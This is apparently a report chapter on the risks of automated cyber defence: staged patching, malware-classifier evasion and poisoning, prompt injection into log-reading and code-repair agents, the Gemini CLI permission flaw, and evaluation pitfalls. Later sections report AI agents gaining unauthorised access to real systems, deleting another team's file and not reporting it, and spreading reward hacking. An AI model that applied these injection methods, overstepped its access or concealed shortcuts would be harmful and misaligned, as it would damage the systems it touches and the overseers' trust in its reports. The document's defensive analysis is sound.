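Withdrawing the update protected computers that had not yet received it, but did little for those that had already crashed. CrowdStrike's driver, which runs inside the core of Windows, loads early during startup to catch malware that also starts early. An affected computer therefore loaded the faulty file, crashed, restarted and loaded it again. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* describes more than eight million systems in such loops. A computer in this state may never stay up long enough to download a correction, so technicians had to repair many by hand. It took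 ten days to bring about 99 per cent of the Windows installations back online.

CrowdStrike made several changes:

- The software now checks the length of the list before it reads a value.
- Engineers test every new set of rules, where previously they had relied partly on tests of the first set.
- Updates go to a small trial group first and then to successively larger groups. The company waits and examines data from each group before it continues, and it rolls the update back if there are problems.
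- Customers can choose where and when they receive these updates.

Staged release would have made the biggest difference. Even if the fault had crashed only half of the machines, a first stage of ten machines would have had a 99.9 per cent chance of revealing it. But the changes listed in the August 2024 analysis did not include a way for a computer that cannot start to restore its previous rules automatically. A security program that loads this early should keep the last version that worked and be able to switch back to it offline after two or three failed starts.

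### PHP2Shell and the price of waiting

The longer a staged release takes, the longer some machines stay unpatched. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can now turn public clues about a flaw into a working exploit, so open-source projects have to release patches faster.

In October 2026 this problem arose on a very large scale. Researchers had used AI to help find two critical flaws, together called PHP2Shell, in PHP, the programming language behind an estimated 70 per cent of websites. The flaws let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. PHP's developers scheduled the patches for 14:00 UTC on 21 October, but details leaked. Tsai's *PHP2Shell* (2026), a running collection of reports, quotes Amazon as saying that its decoy servers recorded an attempt on 17 October. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in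 the wild* (2026) reports that the security company received its first suspicious request about 16 hours before the patch.

InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes how operators at many organisations spent the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the new version and how to tell whether it had installed. A company needs these answers before an emergency, because it cannot release a patch in stages, or at all, without a list of the machines that need it.

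Whether to skip the stages in such a case depends on how quickly attackers are getting in. In an invented example, a company has 10,000 web servers. There is a 2 per cent chance that the patch will break every server that receives it, at a cost of $2,000 each. Patching all of them at once has an expected cost of 0.02 × 10,000 × $2,000 = $400,000. If the company patches 1,000 first and waits six hours, and this reveals any fault, the expected cost of breakage falls to $40,000. But 9,000 servers stay vulnerable for six hours, and a break-in costs $50,000. Waiting is cheaper as long as attackers break into fewer than 1 in 1,250 of the unpatched servers in that time, since

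$360,000 / (9,000 × $50,000) = 0.0008

If one hour is enough to reveal the fault, the company can tolerate attacks six times as frequent. In an emergency, it therefore usually makes sense to try shortening the stages before dropping them, and to start with publicly reachable servers.

On 21 October nobody knew the rate of successful attacks, which turned out to be low at first. GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) reports 209,276 attempts on its sensors by 28 October but only two confirmed successes, both on 28 October and from one address. A success rate can't be calculated from these counts, because many of the sensors may not have been vulnerable. Another researcher's decoy had already recorded a successful attack. Tsai quotes one explanation for the low rate, which is that the exploit needed repeated requests to reach the same part of the server. That is much easier on a quiet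 test machine than on a busy website.

The danger was still real. On 25 October the security company Dream found signs of a campaign, apparently Chinese and assisted by AI, that had taken full control of 25 servers, some of them in an environment affiliated with the US government. Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, gives the number as 24 firewalls. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the emergency was an overreaction. With hindsight, waiting a few hours would have harmed most organisations little, but that does not mean hurrying was unreasonable.

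Some administrators used a temporary protection while they waited. They could switch off a PHP feature that tracks uploads, or reject requests containing uploaded files. Either change takes a few lines of configuration at most and is easy to reverse, though the second also blocks legitimate uploads. A PHP developer warned that only the patch would solve the problem, so these measures could give administrators time for the first stage but could not replace the later ones.

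PeRu reports in *PHP opravuje sedm kritických chyb, phpAfterShell obchází říjnovou záplatu* that a new attack, phpAfterShell, gets round the October PHP patch. PHP's next security releases fixed 17 vulnerabilities, seven of them critical. Organisations that had treated October as a one-off emergency had to find all their PHP servers again.

### The outages of November 2026

A series of large outages the following month drew attention to the opposite risk. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) lists failures at Microsoft on 11 November, the Federal Aviation Administration on 13 November, JPMorgan Chase on 16 November, and Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency (NSA) on 17 November. The US government said there was "zero" indication that the outages were linked or caused by an attack.

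The evidence that hurried patching caused an outage is strongest for the NSA, which lost an internal network for classified communication. The agency described the work as scheduled routine maintenance, but Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that patching after the PHP alert had caused some systems to "not come back up", including at the NSA. CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* adds that several other sources gave the same explanation.

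By 17 November the October patches were nearly four weeks old, long enough for a careful staged release. An internal network is also presumably harder for strangers to reach than a public website, so the NSA had less reason to hurry. We can't tell from Clayton's remark whether the agency skipped a stage or lacked a working rollback. But the remark suggests the same weak point as in the CrowdStrike outage, a system that fails during startup, when the usual remote repair tools may not be running.

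The link to urgent patching is weaker for the other outages. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays reports that banks also attributed outages to patches for flaws found by AI. JPMorgan Chase publicly blamed a software bug that affected its internal hardware systems, which neither confirms nor rules out such a patch as the cause. Apple blamed an internal update.

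Microsoft's outage shows a limit of staged release. The company found a "latent defect" in a network fix that it had begun to install in the summer. Months of gradual release had not revealed the defect because it caused a failure only in combination with a later server upgrade. A company can reduce this risk by testing new updates on machines that already have the other recent changes, but it cannot test every combination. It therefore also needs a record of which changes are on which machines, so that it can find and reverse an earlier change that turns out to be faulty.

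Former security officials warn that pressure to patch quickly can increase downtime (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems*). Clayton expects more outages as companies and agencies modernise old systems (Slashdot, 2026, *US Intelligence Chief Predicts More Tech Outages As Systems Undergo Upgrades*). AI's role in the NSA's case was to help find the flaws, which left people with more urgent changes to install. Neither the warnings nor the outages show that machine-written patches are worse than others.

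### Automatic updates under the Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) requires manufacturers of digital products, including software, to ensure that security updates can correct vulnerabilities. Where applicable, this includes automatic updates that install within an appropriate time and are switched on by default. Annex I, as reproduced by Prighter, requires manufacturers to give users a clear and easy way to opt out, notice of available updates, and the option to postpone them temporarily. As adopted, the act applies these requirements from 11 December 2027.

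The words "where applicable" exclude many of the systems in this section from the requirement for automatic updates. A recital explains that the requirement does not cover products for professional networks where users would not reasonably expect such updates, especially in critical and industrial settings where an update could interfere with operations. A hospital may therefore have to arrange its own updates for such equipment.

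The clause on updates does not require manufacturers to release them in stages or to let users return to the previous version. Another clause requires that users can reset a product to its original state, but this differs from a rollback because the original state may lack years of security patches. Opting out of updates also means missing the urgent patches, so a company that wants to test updates first is usually better off postponing them for a fixed time, with a faster process for emergencies such as PHP2Shell.

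## How can attackers deceive or misuse an automated defence?

Limits and rollbacks protect against accidental mistakes, but attackers can also cause mistakes deliberately. They can disguise a malicious file so that a classifier passes it, corrupt the data a model learns from, plant instructions in text that an AI agent reads, or trick a system into blocking legitimate users. Researchers have measured attacks that use disguised files and planted instructions in some detail, but there is much less evidence on corrupted training data in real products and on attacks that get legitimate users blocked.

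### Disguising a malicious file

A classifier uses any pattern that separates harmful from harmless files in its training data, even if the pattern has nothing to do with harm. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defense* (Hoffman, Center for Security and Emerging Technology, 2021) compares this to an image classifier that tells wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, and so mistakes a husky for a wolf when someone adds snow to the picture. Attackers can similarly add harmless-looking material to a malicious program so that it resembles legitimate software but still does the same damage, a technique called evasion.

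In July 2019 the Australian company Skylight Cyber showed how to evade CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product built around a neural network. The product seemed to treat files associated with a certain video game as safe, so Skylight attached text from the game to known malware. SecurityWeek reports that, by Skylight's count, this worked for over 83 per cent of 384 malicious files. CERT/CC's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) gives a success rate of 50 per cent in Cylance's own tests. Even at the lower rate, evasion took little effort, since nobody had to rewrite the malware. BlackBerry (2019), which owned Cylance, replied that the method was not a universal bypass and defeated only one of the product's components in certain circumstances.

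Cylance had a fix within three days. The fix made the software check for tampering, trained the model to detect when a few features dominated the score, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. CERT/CC, which coordinates the handling of vulnerabilities, still expected no easy solution, because attackers could almost certainly still exploit the remaining features. It also linked the weakness to design choices meant to prevent false alarms by letting known good programs through, which had allowed attackers to disguise malware as one of those programs.

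Newer detectors are still easy to fool in the laboratory. In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to build an attacking program and tested it on seven Android malware detectors. The program was trained against a stand-in detector, then attacked the target, where it could see only whether each file was classed as malicious. With up to 20 attempts per file, it got 78.8 per cent of the malware past the targets on average. Attackers can often make such attempts in private on their own copy of a product. Hoffman notes that a unit of the Chinese army has bought foreign antivirus software, probably to look for ways around it.

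Hoffman also says that laboratory attacks rarely work in practice, because the altered malware stops functioning or another defence catches it. McFadden and colleagues' attack is less likely to break the malware, because it only adds code and is designed to keep the malware working. But they tested each detector alone, so another defence might still catch the altered malware.

### Why robustness costs accuracy

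A model that ignores every clue an attacker could fake has fewer clues to use. Hoffman argues that robustness against deception may therefore fundamentally conflict with accuracy. A self-driving car maker might reasonably choose the more accurate system if deliberate attacks on it are unlikely. A security model has to predict attacks, so its designers must weigh catching ordinary attacks against catching those designed to deceive it.

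Suppose one classifier checks whether a program deletes backups and whether it contains text from well-known software. It catches 95 per cent of ordinary malware, but none of the malware to which an attacker has added such text. A second, more robust classifier checks only whether the program deletes backups, and catches 80 per cent of both kinds. If a share *s* of the malware carries the added text, the first classifier catches 95 × (1 − *s*) per cent of the total, so the second catches more once *s* exceeds 15/95, or about 16 per cent. That share is likely to rise once attackers learn that the trick works, so a low rate of evasion today is a weak reason to choose the first classifier.

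Hoffman adds that the balance keeps shifting because malware keeps changing. The model therefore has to keep learning, partly from data that attackers have shaped. A vendor that tunes its model to common threats across thousands of customers may also leave a government network exposed to an attack designed for that network.

A monotonic classifier learns only signs of malice, so attackers cannot make a file look safer by adding harmless material. Skylight's trick would have failed against it. Microsoft's antivirus service was already using three such models alongside other defences in 2021. Attackers can still try to hide the signs of malice. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) also notes that an earlier monotonic detector lost a significant amount of detection performance.

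### Adversarial training

The best-tested remedy is adversarial training, which adds disguised malware to the training data. Its objective has two nested parts:

min over φ of E [ max over *x*′ in Δ(*x*) of *L*(*f*(*x*′; φ), *y*) ]

Here *x* is a file, *y* is its correct label, and φ is the set of numbers that training adjusts. The model's verdict is *f*, and the loss *L* is large when the verdict is wrong. Δ(*x*) is the set of altered versions of the file that still work, and E is the average over the training files. The inner part simulates an attacker by finding the altered version of each file that most misleads the current model. The outer part adjusts φ to lower the average loss on those versions, and training alternates between the two parts for many rounds. In the example with two clues, the inner part would add the familiar text to every malicious file, and the model would learn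 to ignore the text.

After 15 rounds, McFadden and colleagues' attack succeeded against only 9.9 per cent of the malware, even with full access to the model. A different attack succeeded against 16.3 per cent. In this experiment, hardening lowered the average F1 score in the first month of use from 80.4 to 74.8. (F1 combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and 100 is perfect.) Over three years, the hardened models scored slightly higher than the ordinary ones.

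Both kinds of model did badly over three years, because nobody updated them. McFadden and colleagues therefore also tested monthly updates, with an attacker whose methods stayed the same throughout:

| Training | F1 over three years | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Original training only | 26.7 | 99.9% |
| Monthly updates | 49.8 | 98.2% |
| Adversarial training only | 29.5 | 0.1% |
| Adversarial training, then monthly updates | 47.9 | 19.4% |
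| The same, with disguised malware in each update | 49.0 | 0.6% |

Ordinary updates gradually removed much of the robustness, as one would expect from Hoffman's argument. Adding disguised malware to each update preserved nearly all of it and lowered F1 by less than one point. The conflict between adapting and staying robust therefore looks manageable as long as attackers do not adapt too.

Adversarial training covers only Δ(*x*), the alterations that the defender thought of, and its protection can collapse when attackers use others. McFadden and colleagues trained models against half of the available alterations. Attacks limited to that half succeeded 8.7 per cent of the time, while attacks that could use all of them succeeded 91.3 per cent of the time.

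Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, similarly found that training a Windows malware detector against either of two attacks gave no dependable protection from the other. One attack slightly changes the numbers that the model receives, without producing a working program. The other, MalGuise, rearranges the malware's instructions.

The drawbacks also varied widely. MalGuise got past the undefended detector 13 per cent of the time. Training on disguised versions of recent malware reduced this to 5 per cent with little loss of detection, but took about three times as long. Disguising the older training files as well reduced it to 3 per cent, but the detector then caught 32 to 44 per cent less ordinary malware, and training took 18 hours instead of a quarter of an hour. Even if every attacker used MalGuise, this last version would probably catch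 less malware than the undefended detector.

### Do several different detectors help?

Using several detectors makes an attacker's job harder only if the detectors make different mistakes. Hoffman warns that separately trained models may learn the same false clues. In McFadden and colleagues' tests, files disguised to fool one detector also fooled another 43.3 per cent of the time. The most unusual target, a detector trained by reinforcement learning, resisted best. Files disguised to fool a detector with a different design, features and training period fooled it only 4.2 per cent of the time, but an attacker who kept adjusting the files still succeeded 41.1 per cent of the time. Using varied detectors therefore helps most against attackers who reuse a disguise.

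Commercial products usually combine different detection methods. *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* (Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector with three layers: signatures (fixed patterns), a classifier that reads the file, and a classifier that judges the program's behaviour in an emulator. In the most robust version, the signatures stopped about 75 per cent of disguised malware, but only about 25 per cent once the attackers knew the signatures and avoided them. That version took over four seconds per file on average, because it ran most harmless programs in the emulator. Checking a million files a day would therefore take about 46 machines, each checking one file at a time. A much faster version caught about 96 per cent of ordinary malware and wrongly flagged about 1 per cent of harmless files, but its third layer stopped almost none of the disguised malware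 that reached it.

The company also has to decide what happens when detectors disagree. If any of three detectors can block a file, an attacker has to fool all three, but their false alarms add up. At a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent each, 10 million harmless events could produce up to 30,000 false alarms, compared with 10,000 from one detector. If all three must agree before a file is blocked, there are fewer false alarms, but the attacker only has to fool one. Using several detectors improves the trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms but doesn't remove it.

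### Poisoning the training data

Poisoning tampers with training data to change what a model learns, whereas evasion deceives a model that is already trained. For example, an attacker can plant a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the model treat any file with a certain mark as safe. Hoffman reports that an attacker might need to tamper with only 1 per cent of the training samples, which would be about 32,000 files in a malware dataset the size of EMBER2024.

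In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds a mark to harmless files. The files are correctly labelled as harmless, and the model learns to associate the mark with safety. Malware with the same mark may then pass as harmless. *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors* (2026) points out that threat feeds from outside the company give attackers a way to introduce such files. The attack is hard to notice because the model behaves normally on unmarked files. *RAMP* (2026) describes clean-label attacks as much harder to carry out effectively than attacks with false labels.

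Attackers can also exploit analysts' feedback. To save effort, many systems ask people to label only the cases that would teach the model most. *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities* (2025) adapts clean-label attacks to these systems, so that people help the attacker even when they label every case correctly. Having a second analyst confirm each override protects a model from wrong labels, but it would not stop this attack. An intruder might also introduce unusual activity gradually, until the detector treats it as normal.

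Documented cases outside the laboratory are rare and ambiguous. Someone once uploaded mutated variants of ransomware to VirusTotal, whose data many antivirus companies share. Hoffman says this "may have been an attempt" to poison the data.

A company can limit how much of its training data comes from any one source, delay training on new files, and keep earlier models for comparison. The first two measures reduce accuracy on new threats because they exclude or delay the newest examples. Comparing models on a standard test set would reveal general damage but probably not a backdoor, since the test files do not contain the mark that triggers it.

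### Instructions hidden in logs

A language model receives both its task and its evidence as text, so it may treat part of the evidence as an instruction. Exploiting this is called prompt injection, and it is especially easy in security work because attackers write much of the evidence. A web server, for instance, records parts of each request exactly as the sender wrote them.

Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, tested whether text in log entries could mislead GPT-4o-mini, a small and now dated model. The model classified artificial log entries, summarised them and recommended responses, with 120 malicious entries in each test. Blunt commands to ignore earlier instructions never changed a classification, but false claims of authority led the model to label 68 per cent of the malicious entries as harmless. Telling the model that the log fields were untrusted reduced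 this to 15 per cent.

Summaries were the weakest point. Text that imitated the end of the log worked in 96 per cent of cases, and in 38 per cent when the model had to use a fixed template. The model usually left the attack out or played it down rather than explicitly calling the event harmless, so software that checked only for a "harmless" label would have missed nearly all of these failures. An analyst who read only the summary would miss them too.

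Across all tasks and types of injection, attacks succeeded 26.6 per cent of the time without defences and 11.8 per cent of the time with the strongest defence. Pandey and Bhujang recommend making the model cite the log fields that support a verdict of "harmless", and treating its output as only advisory for serious alerts. People then have to read more of the raw logs, which takes up some of the time that automation saved.

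### Bug reports that ask for a vulnerability

Attackers can also target the agents that write patches. In *Adversarial Testing of Automated Program Repair Agents for Security Vulnerabilities* (September 2026), Trad, Chen and colleagues took 150 real repair tasks and wrote five adversarial bug reports for each. Every report described the real bug but added a plausible technical requirement that would create a vulnerability, such as a way to run commands or exhaust the computer's resources. Three models produced a patch that passed the project's tests and contained the vulnerability in an average of 51.7 per cent of cases.

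Trad and colleagues kept only reports that had already worked on a trial agent with a different model. An untested report would probably succeed less often, though a real attacker could also test reports beforehand. Claude Opus 4.5 produced vulnerable patches for 85.4 per cent of the reports it received, but it received only the 206 that had fooled all three other models, so this rate does not show that it is worse than they are. Trad and colleagues suggest that better coding models might be easier to fool because they follow instructions more closely, but the test was too selective to show whether this is true.

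Automatic checks were often wrong. Language models that read only the bug report classified it correctly 62.3 per cent of the time, and static analysers that examined only the patch were correct 39.4 per cent of the time. Models given the report, the patch and the analysers' findings averaged 65.9 per cent accuracy, and the best model reached 75.8 per cent. In a sample of 600 missed attacks, the models had mistaken 359 for ordinary fixes or features. In another 161, they had looked for an explicit statement of malicious intent.

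The current products wait for a developer's approval, which gives the developer a chance to notice the extra code. The most useful question to ask is whether the bug could be fixed without that code. Answering it takes longer than checking that the tests pass, which slows the review.

### The Gemini CLI flaw and the value of fewer permissions

Prompt injection is most dangerous when the agent can act. Gemini CLI is Google's open-source coding agent, and some projects run it automatically to sort incoming bug reports. GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), published in April, describes two faults in it and gives them the maximum severity of 10.0. In one, Gemini CLI automatically trusted the settings in its working folder when it ran without a user present. An attacker might have supplied those settings, and exploiting this fault did not involve deceiving a model.

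The other fault made prompt injection far more harmful. In a mode that approves actions automatically, Gemini CLI ignored the owner's detailed list of allowed commands. An owner who meant to permit one harmless command had in effect permitted every command. *My Agentic Trust Issues* (Lisichkin, 2026) explains how researchers at Pillar Security found a path from a single public bug report to control of Gemini CLI's own code repository. An attacker could then have tampered with software that many developers use. *A WIF Of Fresh Access* (Lisichkin, August 2026) describes another path, from a bug report to a Google Cloud project.

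Google's fix enforces the list and requires owners to declare that they trust a folder. But some existing workflows may "fail silently" until their owners adjust the settings, according to the GitHub Advisory Database.

Tight permissions would have prevented most of the possible harm. If an agent that sorts bug reports can only attach labels, an attacker can at most make it attach a wrong one. But permissions cannot prevent an agent from being misled within its task. Trad and colleagues' agents needed permission to change code, and that permission was enough for them to add a vulnerability. The model in Pandey and Bhujang's test could not take any action, but its summaries could still hide an attack. Restricting its answer to a few fixed labels did not help much, since false claims of authority still misled it on 33 per cent of the malicious entries.

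### Provoking the defence into blocking

Attackers can also exploit a defence that reacts too readily. If a system disables accounts after suspicious logins, an attacker can lock out a manager by creating suspicious logins on the manager's account. If it isolates machines that seem infected, an attacker can cut off a server that the company needs by leaving signs of infection on it.

There is little public evidence about deliberate attacks of this kind on learned defences. In the closest experiment, by Nyberg and colleagues, a rule that reacted to every alert did worse than no defence. The false alerts were accidental, but forged ones could do the same harm.

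Forged evidence also makes a confidence score misleading. Suppose 90 of every 100 alarms about hospital servers have been real. That is above the 87 per cent threshold at which the earlier decision rule favoured isolating a server without human approval. If an attacker adds 25 forged alarms for every 100, only 90 of every 125, or 72 per cent, are real. The system should now seek approval first, but it will keep reporting 90 per cent until somebody investigates the new alarms.

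Attackers may also try to overload a defence. Ponte and colleagues found that disguised files slowed their detector even when it caught them, because more of them reached the emulator, which takes about eight seconds per file. About 10,000 such files would occupy one machine for almost a day. The researchers plan to study whether attackers could exploit this systematically. A company has to decide in advance what the system does when the queue is full, because attackers can slip malware in if it lets unchecked files through, but holding them all back would stop the company's mail.

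A company can reduce the damage from a deceived defence by limiting how many machines the system may isolate and by making its blocks expire. The company can also require evidence that an outsider cannot easily forge, such as a record from inside the affected machine, or choose a milder response. For example, asking a manager for a second proof of identity stops most password thieves without locking the manager out. These precautions slow the response to real attacks.

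## What evidence shows that an automated defence remains reliable?

An automated defence that passed its tests last year may no longer work. Attackers may have changed their methods, the vendor may have changed the model, or somebody may have tampered with it. A company therefore has to keep collecting evidence of the system's reliability for as long as the system runs.

### Trust and reliance

In *Trusting Artificial Intelligence in Cybersecurity, a Double-Edged Sword* (2019), Taddeo, McCutcheon and Floridi argued that trust is the wrong aim for AI in security. They define trust as handing over a task with little or no control over how it is done, and reliance as handing it over while keeping some control, including the ability to stop it.

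Trust makes sense when past behaviour is a good guide to future behaviour. For a learned defence it is a poor guide, because a good record does not show how the system will respond to a new kind of attack. A system with a backdoor also behaves normally until an attacker uses it. Testing cannot fill this gap, since nobody can try every possible altered input. Taddeo and colleagues still favour giving such work to AI, but they want standards to require three controls:

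- The provider develops the model in house and collects and checks its own training data, because outside cloud and training services give attackers a way in.
- The provider uses adversarial training, described in the previous section, with attacks of a specified quality.
- The provider monitors the system constantly against a clone, a second copy that runs in a controlled environment and regularly faces simulated attacks. If the deployed system starts to behave differently from the clone, an alarm goes off.

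The first control is the least realistic today, since many 2026 products run on language models that only a few companies can build. The clone is a good way to detect tampering after deployment, but it can't reveal a backdoor that poisoned data planted before the copy was made, because both systems will have it and behave alike. A system that learns from new data will also differ from its clone for legitimate reasons, so somebody has to decide how large a difference should raise an alarm. Taddeo and colleagues accept that all three controls may cost too much for ordinary businesses, and insist on them only for national security and critical infrastructure.

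Constant supervision doesn't have to slow the system, because a comparison with a clone runs alongside it. If a person had to approve every isolation, the system would lose the speed that justified automation, and Microsoft's could not have contained the QNET computer in 128 seconds. But the comparison reveals a fault only after the system has acted on it. If a faulty system wrongly isolates ten machines an hour, an alarm within an hour limits the damage to about ten machines, while a monthly review could allow 7,200.

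### Why accuracy falls over time

Concept drift is change in the world that makes a trained model less accurate over time. It happens in many fields, but in security attackers cause much of it on purpose. *Trident* (2026) cites a finding that malware developers often submit early versions of their programs to public detection tools, presumably to see which ones are detected.

Ten-fold cross-validation, the usual way to test a classifier, does not reveal this problem. Researchers shuffle their data, divide it into ten parts, train on nine and test on the tenth, repeating until they have tested on every part. Malware comes in families of similar variants, so shuffling puts some members of nearly every family into the training data. In real use, a classifier must also classify malware from families that did not exist when it was trained.

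*TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) measured how much difference this makes by testing two well-known Android malware detectors, DREBIN and MaMaDroid, on 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10 per cent of them malware. The table gives the detectors' F1 scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

| How they divided the apps | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| At random (ten-fold cross-validation) | 0.91 | 0.83 |
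| Trained on later apps, tested on earlier ones | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Harmless and malicious apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Trained on 2014, tested on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

Only the last row resembles real use. In the third row, a classifier can do well by recognising an app's age, for instance from Android functions that did not exist when the malicious apps were written.

The share of malware in the test matters just as much. When malware made up 90 per cent of both the training and the test apps, the two detectors scored 0.94 and 0.96 even with the apps in the right order, but a program that called every app malicious would score about 0.95.

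Pendlebury and colleagues therefore propose that researchers train only on apps older than the test apps, take harmless and malicious apps from the same period, and use a realistic share of malware in the test. They also propose a measure called AUT, which averages a detector's score over the months of the test. This average can hide a decline. A detector that stays at 0.6 and one that falls steadily from 0.9 to 0.3 have the same AUT, but the second needs retraining much more urgently.

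Newer detectors still decay over time. Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *McNdroid*, tested conventional and deep-learning detectors on what they believe is the largest Android dataset of its kind, and found that performance clearly declined as the time gap between training and testing grew. Over long gaps, combining several kinds of features worked better than using the best single kind. *LAMDA* (2025) found a similar decline in F1, but the false positive rate stayed low and stable, probably because harmless apps change less than malware does. This makes the decay hard for supervisors to notice, because the detector mostly misses more attacks without raising more of the false alarms that users would complain about.

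The standard remedy is to have experts label some of the newest files and retrain the model on them. *Trident* describes this as effective but slow and expensive. However, an extended version of *TESSERACT* (2024) reports that classifiers may not stay consistent even with retraining, and in McFadden and colleagues' three-year test, monthly updates recovered only part of the loss.

Correct labels can take a month or more to arrive, so it helps to detect drift without them. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) does this by comparing the features of new files with those of older ones. Abrupt changes are the easiest to detect, while gradual and recurring ones need more sophisticated methods. A detected change is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that accuracy has fallen. For example, a new version of Android could change the features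 of every harmless app without affecting detection. The comparison can also miss a real problem, because a single new malware family could evade the detector without changing the overall data much.

### Errors in published evaluations

Testing on shuffled data is one of many mistakes that make security systems look better than they are. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020), Arp and colleagues examined 30 papers from leading security conferences and found such mistakes widespread. Their catalogue has ten:

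- data that do not represent real use
- wrong labels
- training on information that would not be available in practice, such as files from the future
- reliance on clues unrelated to the task
- settings tuned on the test data
- no comparison with a simpler method
- unsuitable measures of performance
- disregard for how rare attacks are
- tests only in the laboratory
- unrealistic assumptions about the attacker

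Several of these problems affect results discussed earlier, such as those for defenders that have only run in a simulator. A team can easily tune on the test data by accident. If it tries 100 alarm thresholds and reports the one that did best on the test files, part of the result is luck, and the system will probably do worse on new files.

Language models have added further problems to security research. In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) looked for nine pitfalls in 72 papers from 2023 and 2024 that used or studied language models in security. Every paper had at least one pitfall, and the papers discussed only 15.7 per cent of those found. Papers on repairing vulnerabilities had the most pitfalls on average.

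Eight of the 15 papers on detecting vulnerabilities used at least one model that accepts at most 512 tokens (word fragments), but about half of the vulnerable functions in three standard datasets are longer than that. For these longer functions, the model may never have received the faulty line.

Test data can also leak into training data. When Evertz and colleagues deliberately added a fifth of the test examples to a model's training data, its F1 score rose by 0.08 to 0.11. They found no sign of leakage in seven existing models, none of which could complete any of 100 functions from a public set of vulnerabilities. This is reassuring but not conclusive, since a model could benefit from having seen a function without being able to reproduce it. The apparently memorised patches in the PatchBench study are another reason for caution.

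For a company that already uses a language model, the most important pitfall is not knowing exactly which version it has. Nearly three quarters of the papers did not identify their models precisely enough for others to repeat the work. Evertz and colleagues tested several versions of GPT-4 on detecting hateful posts, a task outside software security. One version caught 82 per cent of them and a later one caught 41 per cent. The later version raised fewer false alarms, so it was stricter about what counts as hateful, not simply worse. In a security product, a similar change could halve the number of attacks detected without producing an error message.

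### What a clean record proves

Suppose an agent has completed 300 test runs without a harmful action. If the true rate of harmful actions is *p* and the runs are independent, the probability of *n* clean runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which so clean a record would have only a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For 300 runs, the bound is 3/300, or 1 per cent. The last column of the table applies each bound to a system that takes 1,000 actions a day.

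| Clean runs | The rate could still be as high as | Harmful actions a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% | about 36,500 |
| 300 | 1% | 3,650 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 365 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | about 37 |

Showing that the rate of harmful actions is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs without a harmful action. If one occurs, the upper bound on the rate rises to about 4.7/*n*, where *n* is the number of runs, so the company would need about 47,000 runs to support the same claim.

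The calculation also assumes that somebody would notice every harmful action. If reviewers notice only half of them, the bound doubles to 6/*n*. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search that missed one. In July, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 records of security tests and found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. The search had overlooked a set of tests that also had internet access, and a fourth case turned up there in August. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records and found no further cases as serious. Most of those records came from situations where such an attack may not have been possible, so four in 481 million is not a useful estimate of the rate.

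The weakest assumption in random testing is that inputs are independent of one another. Suppose one input in 10,000 fools a classifier. A company that tests 300 random inputs will probably find nothing, but an attacker can search for that input and reuse it. The failure rate is 0.01 per cent in random tests but may be close to 100 per cent under attack. More random tests would not solve this, so the company also has to pay people to attack the system and adapt their attacks to its responses. If they fail, that shows only that they did not find a way in within the time they had.

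Repeated tests can also depend on one another. If 300 runs consist of 30 scenarios repeated ten times, and each scenario nearly always ends the same way, the runs provide an amount of evidence closer to that of 30 independent runs than 300. Sharing information between agents can make runs dependent too. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran experiments with about 20,000 agents, some in networks of 256. In these networks, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour also cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. A network in which no agent happens to cheat first may therefore produce hundreds of clean runs that are weak evidence of how the next network will behave.

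### When the agent itself misbehaves

An agent can also cause harm without being attacked, by taking a forbidden shortcut to finish its task. The security company Gray Swan began publishing measurements of this in December 2026. Its test has 25 scenarios, and *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan runs each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of program files. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

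Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives cheating rates of 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 1.1 per cent for GPT-6.2 Sol and 8.0 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Faisal reports 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The lowest rates probably rest on very few cheating runs, so the difference between 0.8 and 1.1 per cent means little. A company choosing a model for a defensive agent should still take into account the difference between 0.8 and 62.8 per cent, which is far too large to be chance. These rates come from ordinary tasks, however, and may differ in security work.

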